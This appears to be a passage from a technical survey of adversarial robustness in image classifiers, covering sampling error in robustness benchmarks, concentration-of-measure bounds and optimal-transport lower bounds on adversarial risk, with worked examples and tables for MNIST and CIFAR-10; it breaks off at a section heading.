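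Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so an error very close to a decision boundary may exist in one calculation and not in the other. A verifier that allows any real colour value can also find an error that disappears when the image is saved with 256 levels per colour. The exact error can therefore be higher for real-valued perturbations than for digital images, although a valid certificate for the real-valued ball covers both.

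### Sampling error

Even the exact error on a test set is only an estimate of the risk under the data distribution. If the evaluator fixes the classifier and the attack and then draws $m$ independent test inputs, the measured error is an unbiased estimate of $R_A$, the attack's error rate on unlimited data. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and $R_A$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R_A(1-R_A)}{m}}.$$

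When the error rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 test inputs and 0.5 points for 10,000. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, whose measured error is 26.29%, the standard error is 0.44 points.

Certificates and sampling margins can be combined to estimate both a lower and an upper limit on corrupted-instance risk, while an attack alone can supply only the lower limit. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the exact error on the test images is between 63.17% and 64.51%. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval of 62.2% to 65.4% for the network's corrupted-instance risk.

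When two classifiers are compared on the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If these make up a share $d$ of the $m$ images, the standard error of the difference is at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$. The top two CIFAR-10 classifiers are 0.61 points apart. If $d$ were 4%, the standard error would be 0.2 points and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. If $d$ were 40%, the standard error would be 0.63 points and chance could easily explain the gap. The second classifier contains the first one's network, so a small $d$ is more likely.

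These formulas fail if someone chooses the classifier by its result on the same test inputs. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true error rate of 50% and their sampling errors are independent. The lowest measured error among them will, by chance, average about 48.7% on 10,000 inputs and about 46% on 1,000. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the bias, but the selected classifier's measured error is still too low on average.

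If a list of classifiers is fixed in advance, a wider margin can cover all of them at once. On 10,000 inputs, the 1.4-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one classifier grows to 2.0 points for all 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel lists at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. This calculation does not apply if researchers use earlier results on the test images to design the next classifier, because the list then depends on those images. A new test set that nobody has used to make choices gives an unbiased estimate again.

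Choosing or tuning an attack on the test inputs is less of a problem, because it cannot raise the measured error above the exact error on the test set. But selecting classifiers by their accuracy under one attack favours those whose errors that attack misses. RobustBench therefore invites outside evaluations with attacks adapted to each defence.

Average error on typical inputs is also a poor guide to error on unusual ones. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images that seemed close to a decision boundary, and then trained a network to resist attacks. Among the relabeled images whose wrong label the network had learned, a perturbation within 8/255 restored the original label for 91.10%, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82%. The difference shows that some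 inputs can be far easier to attack than the average suggests, but it does not mean that the ordinary test missed errors, because the relabeled images are not a random sample from the data distribution.

### Language models

For a chatbot, neither the ball nor the optimum has an agreed definition. An attacker can often write any prompt, so there may be no original input to measure a distance from. Even when there is one, the number of changed words doesn't reliably measure the change in meaning, because changing one word can reverse the meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. The output is open-ended text, so someone must decide which answers count as errors. A reported attack success rate therefore depends on the allowed prompts, the number of attempts and the judge, and there is usually no known maximum to compare it with.

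Verifiers can handle text if the set of possible rewordings is replaced with a simpler set. Ladner and colleagues describe the safeNLP benchmark, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and a small network classifies the list. The designers generated variations of each sentence meant to keep its meaning, and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. A verifier can determine whether the small network gives the right answer throughout that box. But the box may contain lists that no sentence produces, and may leave out the lists for paraphrases that the designers did not generate.

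## Comparing concentration bounds with measured error

A concentration bound puts a lower limit on the error-region risk of every classifier whose standard risk is at least some value $\alpha$, whereas a certificate limits the error of one classifier. The bound depends on the data distribution, the metric and the radius, but not on the training method. Researchers have estimated such bounds for image datasets and compared them with measured errors.

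### The concentration function

Write $D(E)$ for the probability that a random input lies in a set $E$, and $E^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ for the set after enlarging it by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. The concentration function is the smallest probability that a set of probability at least $\alpha$ can have after this enlargement:

$$\kappa(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\big\{D(E^{\oplus\varepsilon}):\ D(E)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

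Papers usually write it as $h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)$, where $\mu$ is the data distribution, but $\kappa$ avoids confusion with the classifier $h$.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, connected concentration to adversarial risk. Take a classifier with standard risk at least $\alpha$, and let $E$ be its error region. Then $D(E)\ge\alpha$, so $E$ is one of the sets in the definition. An input has an error in its ball exactly when it lies in $E^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, so

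$$R_{\mathrm{ER}}=D(E^{\oplus\varepsilon})\ \ge\ \kappa(\alpha,\varepsilon).$$

No higher limit could hold for all these classifiers, because for any set $E$ there is a classifier that matches the ground truth outside $E$ and is wrong everywhere inside it. Researchers call $1-\kappa$ the intrinsic robustness of the task. A classifier that reaches this robustness may still be impossible to learn from data.

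Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Among sets of probability 0.10, those at the ends grow least. For example, the interval from 0 to 0.10 grows to probability 0.15, so $\kappa(0.10,0.05)=0.15$. The earlier classifier that errs between 0.5 and 0.6 has the same standard risk, but its error region grows on both sides, to probability 0.20.

In many dimensions, sets can grow much faster. For standard Gaussian inputs and $\ell_2$ distance, the sets that grow least are half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, and

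$$\kappa(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. A classifier with a standard risk of 1% therefore has an error-region risk of at least 50% at radius 2.33 and 99% at radius 4.65, whatever the dimension. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical input has length 55, so 2.33 is only about 4% of its length.

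### Distributions that make every imperfect classifier vulnerable

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* extends such results to any concentrated distribution, meaning one in which slightly enlarging any set of probability at least one half makes it cover nearly all the probability. If enlarging any such set by $b$ leaves out probability less than $\alpha$, then a classifier with standard risk $\alpha$ has an error-region risk above one half at radius $b$.

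To see why, suppose the risk were one half or less. Then the inputs farther than $b$ from every error would have probability at least one half. Enlarging that set by $b$ would leave out probability less than $\alpha$, too little to contain the whole error region, so some error would be within $b$ of the set, contradicting the definition of the set. The risk is therefore above one half, and enlarging the error region by another $b$ raises it above $1-\alpha$.

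Distributions with independent coordinates are concentrated under the Hamming distance. For strings of 10,000 independent symbols, an inequality the paper takes from Talagrand implies that a classifier with 1% standard risk reaches 50% error-region risk once an adversary can change about 230 symbols. For uniformly random bits, Diochnos and colleagues obtained a lower figure, about 117, from an exact description of the sets that grow least. For 99% risk, they obtained about 234.

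These theorems prove that errors exist nearby but don't give a way to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that, in some concentrated spaces, an attacker can find these errors in polynomial time.

### From the theorem to a measured error

An optimal attack on unlimited test data measures corrupted-instance risk, which differs from error-region risk by at most the truth-change rate $\beta(\varepsilon)$. The theorem therefore gives

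$$R_{\mathrm{CI}}\ \ge\ \kappa(\alpha,\varepsilon)-\beta(\varepsilon).$$

If small perturbations never change the true label, the full bound $\kappa$ applies.

The full bound fails for the classifier that always answers 0 on inputs between 0 and 1. Its standard risk is 0.50, so the full bound is $\kappa(0.50,0.05)=0.55$. No perturbation changes the classifier's answer, so its corrupted-instance risk is also 0.50, which is below the bound. Subtracting the truth-change rate of 0.10 gives the weaker bound of 0.45, which holds.

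If the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the full bound applies to corrupted-instance risk even if people would say some perturbations change the label. The nearest-class function from earlier can then serve as the ground truth, because $\kappa$ does not depend on the labels. The sampled images meet this separation condition in MNIST at radius 0.3 and in CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Estimating the limit from images

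No one can calculate $\kappa$ for photographs directly, because the distribution is unknown and there are too many possible sets to check. Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the distribution with a sample and searched only sets of a simple shape. For $\ell_\infty$ distance, they used everything outside a collection of boxes:

1. Sort the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep a share $q$ from the most crowded parts of the dataset.
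2. Group these images into $T$ clusters and put a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. After enlargement, an image is safe only if its whole ball stays inside the boxes.
4. Adjust $q$ until the error region holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the images and its enlargement holds as few as possible.

They then measured the region and its enlargement on test images. For $\ell_2$ distance, they built the error region from balls instead. To compare the results with published classifiers, they set $\alpha$ close to each classifier's clean error:

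| Data and radius | Classifier's clean error | Region found | Region after enlargement | Classifier's measured adversarial error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 1.20% | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% | 2.42 points |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$, 1.5 | 1.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% | 17.88 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 12.70% | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% | 23.75 points |

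They concluded from the two $\ell_\infty$ rows that the MNIST classifier was close to its limit and that concentration could not fully explain the CIFAR-10 error.

### What could close the gaps

Apart from sampling error, the measured adversarial error $\hat M$ is at most $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$, which is at most $R_{\mathrm{ER}}+\beta(\varepsilon)$. If a classifier's error-region risk is exactly $\kappa$, then

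$$\beta(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \hat M-\kappa.$$

If the estimates of $\kappa$ are accurate, the truth-change rate would have to be at least 2.42% on MNIST and 23.75% on CIFAR-10 for the two $\ell_\infty$ classifiers to be at their limits.

The truth-change rate on MNIST is high enough. In the human study by Tramèr and colleagues, a program found label changes within radius 0.3 for 21% of digits. But these changes probably widen the gap, because a network trained to resist attacks at that radius matched people's new label on none of the changed digits. Its error-region risk is therefore at least about 21%. If the classifier in the table behaves the same way, its risk is about 13 points above the estimated limit.

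In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images no longer showed the original object after the attack. The truth-change rate could be much higher, but that alone would not close the gap. Closing it would also require that, for nearly a quarter of the test images, every answer that contradicts the recorded label is correct and the ball around the image contains no other error.

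Even if label changes meant that the published classifier is at its error-region limit, another classifier could still have a lower measured error. The sampled classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so some classifier has the error region in the table and a corrupted-instance error of 29.21% on those images.

### An upper estimate of a lower limit

The minimum over some of the sets is at least as large as the minimum over all of them, so 8.28% and 29.21% are upper estimates of $\kappa$, apart from sampling error. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe their figures as estimated lower bounds on the adversarial risk of existing classifiers, but a classifier could have a lower risk if its error region had a shape they did not search.

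This strengthens the CIFAR-10 conclusion, because the true gap can only be larger. The MNIST conclusion no longer follows, because the true limit could be far below 8.28%. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to $\kappa$ as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, but their proof does not show how close the estimate is with 10 or 40 boxes.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) divides the estimation error into three parts. The first two, restricting the shape of the sets and failing to find the best set of that shape, can only make the estimate too high. The third, sampling error, can make it too high or too low.

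Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead of boxes. Enlarging a half-space by $\varepsilon$ gives another half-space, so its growth is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier errs on the darkest 5% of images. A perturbation of 8/255 can lower an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only images slightly brighter than the cut-off become vulnerable. They looked for directions like brightness, along which images vary widely compared with the change an attacker can make. They started from the main directions of variation in the data and kept the half-space whose enlargement covered the fewest images.

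They first tested both methods on Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, for which the true value of $\kappa$ is known. At $\alpha=5\%$ and radius 1 it is 25.95%. The estimates on test data were:

| Data | $\ell_\infty$ radius | $\alpha$ | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 5% | 89.75% | 26.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
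| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.17% | 5.56% |

The MNIST half-space contained 1.25% of test images before enlargement, slightly more than the published classifier's clean error of 1.20%. The classifier's measured error of 10.70% is therefore about 9 points above an achievable error-region risk, rather than 2.42 points. There is no longer evidence that the classifier was close to the limit.

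The 6.28% for CIFAR-10 replaces the 18.13% found with boxes at the same $\alpha$, but not the 29.21%, which is for a classifier with 12.70% clean error. Since $\kappa$ cannot be below $\alpha$, the limit at 5% clean error is between 5% and about 6.3%. An imperfect classifier need not have much more error under attack than without one, so concentration explains very little of the measured error on this benchmark.

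### Requiring uncertain labels

Training is unlikely to produce a classifier that fails on the darkest 5% of images. Zhang and Evans object that the concentration function would be the same if the labels were random. In their example with two Gaussian classes, the error region that grows least is far from the class boundary. The classifier with the lowest possible error-region risk for a given standard risk therefore errs on inputs that any sensible method would get right.

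They restricted the search to error regions whose average label uncertainty is at least $\gamma$:

$$\kappa_\gamma(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\big\{D(E^{\oplus\varepsilon}):\ D(E)\ge\alpha,\ \mathrm{LU}(E)\ge\gamma\big\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{LU}(E)$ is the average of their label-uncertainty score over $E$. The score runs from 0, when everyone chooses the assigned label, to 2, when everyone chooses the same other label. They calculated the scores from CIFAR-10H, which records several people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

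Classifiers tend to misclassify the uncertain images. For the robust classifiers that Zhang and Evans took from RobustBench, the average uncertainty of misclassified images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set, so they set $\gamma=0.17$. For classifiers with at least 8% clean error, they estimated that the highest possible robustness at radius 8/255 was about 82%, down from 90% without the label condition. The best classifier at the time had 66% accuracy under attack, so the condition reduced the unexplained gap from 24 points to 16.

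The 82% is also a one-sided estimate. Zhang and Evans searched only unions of cubes, placed one at a time, so there may be an uncertain region that grows less, in which case the true limit on robustness would be above 82%. Some of the drop from 90% may therefore come from the search rather than the label condition, although the same search gave higher estimates without the condition.

Scores have risen since then. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under the best known attack, about 8 points below the estimated limit. Its clean error is 6.32%, and a lower clean error can only raise the limit, so the gap may be larger. Other classifiers have also passed the old record. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one at 70.69%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it ranks fifth. The comparison assumes that the new classifiers' errors are still at least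 as uncertain as $\gamma$ requires. This is plausible because Zhang and Evans found that error regions became more uncertain as classifiers became more accurate.

### Uncertain labels and robust ground truth

When Zhang and Evans compare their limit with benchmark scores, they assume that small perturbations preserve the true label. But their condition selects images that people label differently, so the assumption is least secure for the images that determine their limit.

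If perturbations could change the true label only for images with uncertainty above 0.7, the truth-change rate would be at most about 2%, too low to account for the remaining 8 points. If they could change it for every image with uncertainty above 0.1, the rate could approach 20%, more than enough to account for them. CIFAR-10H cannot show which case is closer to reality, because people labelled only unaltered images.

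Comparing 82% with 73.71% as benchmark scores does not require the assumption about human labels. The uncertainty condition applies only to images that occur, so the nearest-class function can again serve as the ground truth. The comparison then measures agreement with the recorded labels, some of which most people would reject. When an image's uncertainty is above 1, a classifier that gives the most popular answer counts as wrong.

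An experiment with abstention suggests that the most uncertain images account for few of the errors. Zhang and Evans let a robust classifier decline to answer on the 2% of images with uncertainty above 0.7. Its accuracy under attack was 60.4% on the remaining images, compared with 59.5% on the full test set, which implies that it withstood the attack on only about 15% of the excluded images. But because those images make up only 2% of the test set, they can account for at most 2 percentage points of the 40.5% error.

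### Bounds that do not need the assumption

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues sort the theoretical results by definition of risk. Results about prediction change apply even to perfect classifiers, which the concentration theorem does not cover. As summarised in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), if points are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube and a classifier divides the space into a few regions of non-negligible size, most points have a neighbour in a different region.

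A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues concerns inputs with $n$ values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose probability density is at most $U$, and suppose the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube of possible inputs. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified or within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of a changed prediction with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

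An input counts towards corrupted-instance risk exactly when the model misclassifies the clean input or an attack can change the model's prediction. This bound therefore applies directly to the error measured with an optimal attack, without assuming anything about the true labels of altered inputs.

The difficulty is the density $U$, which is at least $e^{\lambda n}$ if the images of a class occupy a volume $e^{-\lambda n}$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by fitting a box around the images of each class in three datasets. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. They had only 300 original photographs per class and created the rest by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them, so the true volumes may be larger.

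The attacks in the experiments needed a mean squared change of about $10^{-4}$ or less per colour value. For changes of this size, with $\lambda=0.80$ and images of 32 by 32 pixels, the theorem's lower bound on the probability is about $-10^{1066}$. The bound rises above zero only at a mean squared change of about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

Attacks nevertheless needed smaller changes per colour value as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on the same images at different resolutions. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for 90% success against the most robust classifier fell about 6-fold for food photographs and more than 20-fold for AI-generated images. But the larger images have 39 times as many colour values, so the total change measured by $\ell_2$ distance rose by factors of about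 2.6 and 1.3 respectively. Whether high-resolution images are easier to attack therefore depends on whether the radius limits the average change or the total.

The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of neural networks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* also says that concentration by itself likely does not explain practical adversarial examples.

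## Comparing optimal-transport bounds with measured error

Optimal transport is the study of how to pair up the points of two distributions so that a total, such as the distance between paired points, is as small as possible. Optimal-transport bounds apply to the corrupted-instance risk of every classifier, including those that make no errors on clean inputs, whereas concentration bounds apply to the error-region risk of classifiers that already make such errors. Optimal-transport bounds use only the labels of unperturbed inputs, so they don't require the true labels of perturbed ones.

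### Pairing inputs from opposite classes

When the perturbation balls of two inputs with different labels overlap, a deterministic classifier cannot withstand attacks on both, because it assigns only one label to each point in the overlap. If many inputs can be paired this way, every classifier must make many errors under attack.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula. For two equally likely classes, the least adversarial risk that any classifier can have is

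$$\inf_h R_{\mathrm{CI}}(h)=\tfrac12(1-D),\qquad D=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\Pr\big[d(x,z)>2\varepsilon\big],$$

where $x$ comes from one class and $z$ from the other. $D$ is the cost of the cheapest pairing when a pair costs 0 if its inputs are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other and 1 otherwise. When $\varepsilon=0$, the formula gives the lowest possible standard risk.

Suppose eight equally likely inputs lie on a line and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The inputs at 0.10, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.46 have label 0, and those at 0.51, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 have label 1. Pairing 0.42 with 0.51 and 0.46 with 0.55 has transport cost 0, because the inputs in each pair are 0.09 apart, which is within $2\varepsilon$. The other two pairs have cost 1 each, so $D=1/2$ and the lowest possible adversarial risk is 1/4. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.485 achieves this risk. It classifies every unperturbed input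 correctly, and an attacker can fool it on only two of the eight, those at 0.46 and 0.51.

Any pairing gives a valid lower bound on error. A classifier can withstand attacks on both inputs of a pair that costs 1, but on at most one input of a pair that costs 0, so its accuracy under attack is at most (1 + average cost)/2. Pairing 0.46 with 0.51 first would leave no other pair that costs 0, which raises the average cost to 3/4 and weakens the bound to 1/8. Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finitely many inputs, the existence of a classifier that reaches the best bound is essentially the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about matchings in graphs.

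The distance $2\varepsilon$ comes from the same midpoint argument as the separation condition for robust ground truth. Dohmatob notes that the exact formula for distance-based attacks relies on such midpoints. In a space without them, the formula still works if a pair of points has transport cost 0 only when the $\varepsilon$-balls around them overlap.

### The cost of perturbations for Gaussian classes

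Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the problem for two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If every feature is independent with variance 1, the least adversarial risk is

$$\Phi\Big(-\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_2\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z$ is the shift that brings the two classes closest together. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reduce the size of each feature's mean by $\varepsilon$, and can completely erase any feature whose mean is smaller than that.

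For example, suppose one feature has a mean of $\pm1$, 100 others have means of $\pm0.2$, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The attacker can shift the means of all 100 weak features to zero, so the best classifier under attack uses only the strong one.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Corrupted-instance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (uses all features) | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best under attack (uses the strong feature) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

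Zhang and colleagues distinguish a classifier's excess over the lowest possible adversarial risk from the increase in risk that perturbations make unavoidable. For the classifier that uses all features, the adversarial risk of 36.0% consists of the lowest possible standard risk of 1.3%, an unavoidable increase of 19.9 points, and an excess of 14.8 points, which is the only part that better training could remove.

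### Two-class image tasks

No one knows the true distributions of images, so Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for a sample. They used classes 3 and 7 of three datasets: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images per class, measured the distance between each pair of images from opposite classes, and found the optimal pairing with a standard assignment algorithm. They then compared the limit with the error of adversarially trained networks under projected gradient descent attacks.

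*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computes lower bounds for the same tasks, using 5,000 images per class and the cross-entropy loss. The bound for either loss becomes positive as soon as one pair of balls overlaps, so the radii at which this happens can be compared with the 2019 training results. All radii here are $\ell_2$ distances.

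| Task | Clean accuracy of the 2019 network | Largest radius at which training converged | Radius at which the limit leaves zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 3.8 | About 3.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 4.8 | Below 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 1.5 | About 4.0 |

On MNIST, adversarial training still worked at some radii where errors are unavoidable, although the networks' error was above the optimal-transport bound. On CIFAR-10, training failed at radii far below the point where this bound rises above zero. Between radii 1.5 and 4.0, some classifier withstands every attack on the sampled cats and horses, but adversarial training did not find one, so overlap between the sampled classes cannot explain the failure. A stronger attack could only widen the gap between the measured error and the bound, because the measured errors are lower bounds on the networks' true adversarial error.

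The $\ell_\infty$ limits are even less restrictive. For the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks, the limit was almost always 0 below a radius of 0.5. At 0.5 it jumps to 1/2, because a uniformly grey image lies within that distance of every image. For cats and horses, the limit stayed at 0 up to about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from any two classes were 0.212 apart, so the limit for all ten classes stays at 0 until the radius reaches half that distance, 0.106. At 8/255, the limit on the training images is therefore 0, while the leading classifier has a measured error of 26.29% on the test images.

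### More than two classes

With three or more classes, it is not enough to list the pairs of inputs that conflict. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, use a conflict hypergraph, which records every group of inputs from different classes whose balls all share a point. Let $p_v$ be the probability of input $v$, and let $q_v$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer anywhere in its ball. The least adversarial risk is then

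$$1-\max_q \sum_v p_vq_v\qquad\text{subject to } q_v\ge0 \text{ and } \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1 \text{ for every group } e.$$

The constraint holds because the probabilities of the different answers cannot sum to more than 1 at a point shared by all the balls in a group. Each input also counts as a group by itself, so $q_v$ is at most 1.

In the earlier triangle example, with sides of $1.9\varepsilon$, the three balls overlap only in pairs. Setting each $q_v$ to 1/2 therefore satisfies every constraint and gives the randomised classifier's risk of 1/2. If the sides shrink to $1.7\varepsilon$, the three balls share a point, so the three values of $q_v$ can add up to at most 1 and the least risk rises to 2/3.

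The number of groups grows very quickly. For CIFAR-10 at $\ell_2$ radius 4, Dai and colleagues needed about three minutes to calculate a bound from pairs alone, almost three hours to include groups of three, and more than a day to add groups of four. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

They also calculated an upper bound on the least risk. The simplest method is to put the inputs in random order and keep each one that comes before all those it conflicts with. No two of the kept inputs conflict, so some deterministic classifier can withstand attacks on all of them. At small radii, the upper and lower bounds were nearly equal. At radius 3 on CIFAR-10, including 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change the lower bound.

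Trained networks were far from these limits. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), a network trained with a standard robust method had an error of about 60% on its own training images at a radius where the limit was near zero, compared with 67% for guessing. Larger networks had lower error at radius 1 but generally not at larger radii. At radius 3, leaving out the images that even the optimal classifier could not reliably get right raised the error from 57% to 64%.

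Dai and colleagues also compared the limits for all ten classes with the best certified classifiers on a leaderboard. These classifiers had errors of 27% at radius 1.52 and 44% at radius 2 on MNIST, and 60% at radius 1 and 80% at radius 2 on CIFAR-10. They give the limit as 0 in all four cases. But they also report a limit of 0.45% at radius 2 for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, so the limit for all ten digits at that radius must be slightly above zero, which still leaves a gap of more than 40 points.

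The limit also depends on which two classes are compared. Dai and colleagues calculated it for every pair and found high values for only a few, such as 4 and 9 or 7 and 9 in MNIST, and birds and deer in CIFAR-10. The results for classes 3 and 7 therefore do not represent the hardest pairs.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, so part of their excess 0-1 error could come from minimising a different loss. The 2021 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues tests this explanation by keeping the same conflicts but having the optimal classifier minimise the average of $-\log q_v$. If one input conflicts with two inputs of the other class, the classifier with the lowest 0-1 loss misclassifies that input and gets the other two right. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy gives the correct label probability 1/3 on that input and 2/3 on the other two.

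On Fashion-MNIST at radius 5, the lowest possible cross-entropy on the training images was 0.401. A standard adversarially trained network reached 0.451, and a larger one about 0.42. A classifier that always gives both classes probability 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 0.693, so both networks were fairly close to the minimum. Training the smaller network on the optimal classifier's probabilities, adjusted so that the correct class never had too low a probability, reduced its cross-entropy to 0.419. The gap from the minimum was much larger for 0-1 loss, and also for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the choice of loss matters but is not the only cause of the excess error.

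*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends these limits to many classes and to a wide range of losses. One family,

$$\ell_\alpha(q)=\frac{1-q^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

where $q$ is the probability given to the correct label, equals the 0-1 loss at $\alpha=0$ and approaches the cross-entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For an attacker with a fixed radius, the constraints from the conflict hypergraph are the same for every $\alpha$. Below $\alpha=1$, the optimal classifier may give some classes probability 0. From $\alpha=1$ upwards it never does, because the loss would be infinite if one of those classes were correct.

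### What a positive limit implies about the true labels

If perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ never change the true label, no two inputs from different classes are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Every such pair then has transport cost 1, so $D=1$ and the limit is 0. A positive limit is therefore evidence that some perturbations of this size change the true label.

It also gives a lower bound on the truth-change rate. The ground truth is itself a classifier, with a corrupted-instance risk of $\beta(\varepsilon)$, so

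$$\beta(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \inf_h R_{\mathrm{CI}}(h).$$

In the example with eight inputs, the true label switches somewhere between 0.46 and 0.51. Wherever it switches, it must change within the balls of at least a quarter of the inputs. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, Dai and colleagues found a limit of 10.98% at $\ell_2$ radius 3. If the recorded labels are correct, any function that agrees with them must therefore change its label within the balls of at least 10.98% of these training images. This argument does not require anyone to label altered digits.

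If identical inputs can have different labels, getting a bound on $\beta(\varepsilon)$ requires subtracting the lowest possible standard risk from the limit. Labelling mistakes can also make the limit positive. For example, the duplicate SVHN images with conflicting labels give the SVHN training set a limit of at least 1 in 73,257 at every radius.

An optimal-transport bound of 0 does not show that perturbations preserve the true label. The bound for the CIFAR-10 training images is 0 at a perturbation size of 8/255, but in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 7.3% of the test images no longer showed the original object after an attack.

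Concentration bounds depend on how often the classifier errs on clean inputs. They give no information about the eight-input classifier that switches at 0.485, because it makes no clean errors. The optimal-transport limit shows that no classifier has a lower corrupted-instance risk than this one. When the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the optimal-transport limit is 0, but a concentration bound can be positive for an imperfect classifier. No positive lower limit on error-region risk can apply to every classifier, because the ground truth has an error-region risk of 0.

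For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, neither kind of bound accounts for much of the measured error.

### Limits calculated from a sample are too low on average

The least risk on a sample is the lowest risk that any classifier has on those particular inputs, and the best classifier for one sample may do worse on new data. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the corrupted-instance risk of $h$ on a random sample. For every fixed classifier, its expected value is $R_{\mathrm{CI}}(h)$. Since the minimum over classifiers cannot exceed the value for any one of them,

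$$\mathbb E\big[\inf_h\hat R(h)\big]\ \le\ \inf_h R_{\mathrm{CI}}(h).$$

The sample limit is therefore optimistic about how robust a classifier could be. The same reasoning shows that its expected value never falls as the sample grows. Dai and colleagues' limits for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show this effect:

| $\ell_2$ radius | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | Test images (about 1,000 per digit) |
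|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |

The gap between the sample and population limits can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose each input has 3,072 independent standard Gaussian features and a fair coin decides its label. Every classifier then has a risk of at least 1/2, even without an attack. But in a sample of 5,000 inputs per class, the closest two inputs with different labels will be about 73 apart, so the sample limit will be 0 up to a radius of about 36. In the 2021 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues, the gap likewise grew with the dimension in experiments with overlapping Gaussian classes. A sample limit of 0 for photographs is therefore weak evidence that the population limit is 0.

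### Confidence intervals

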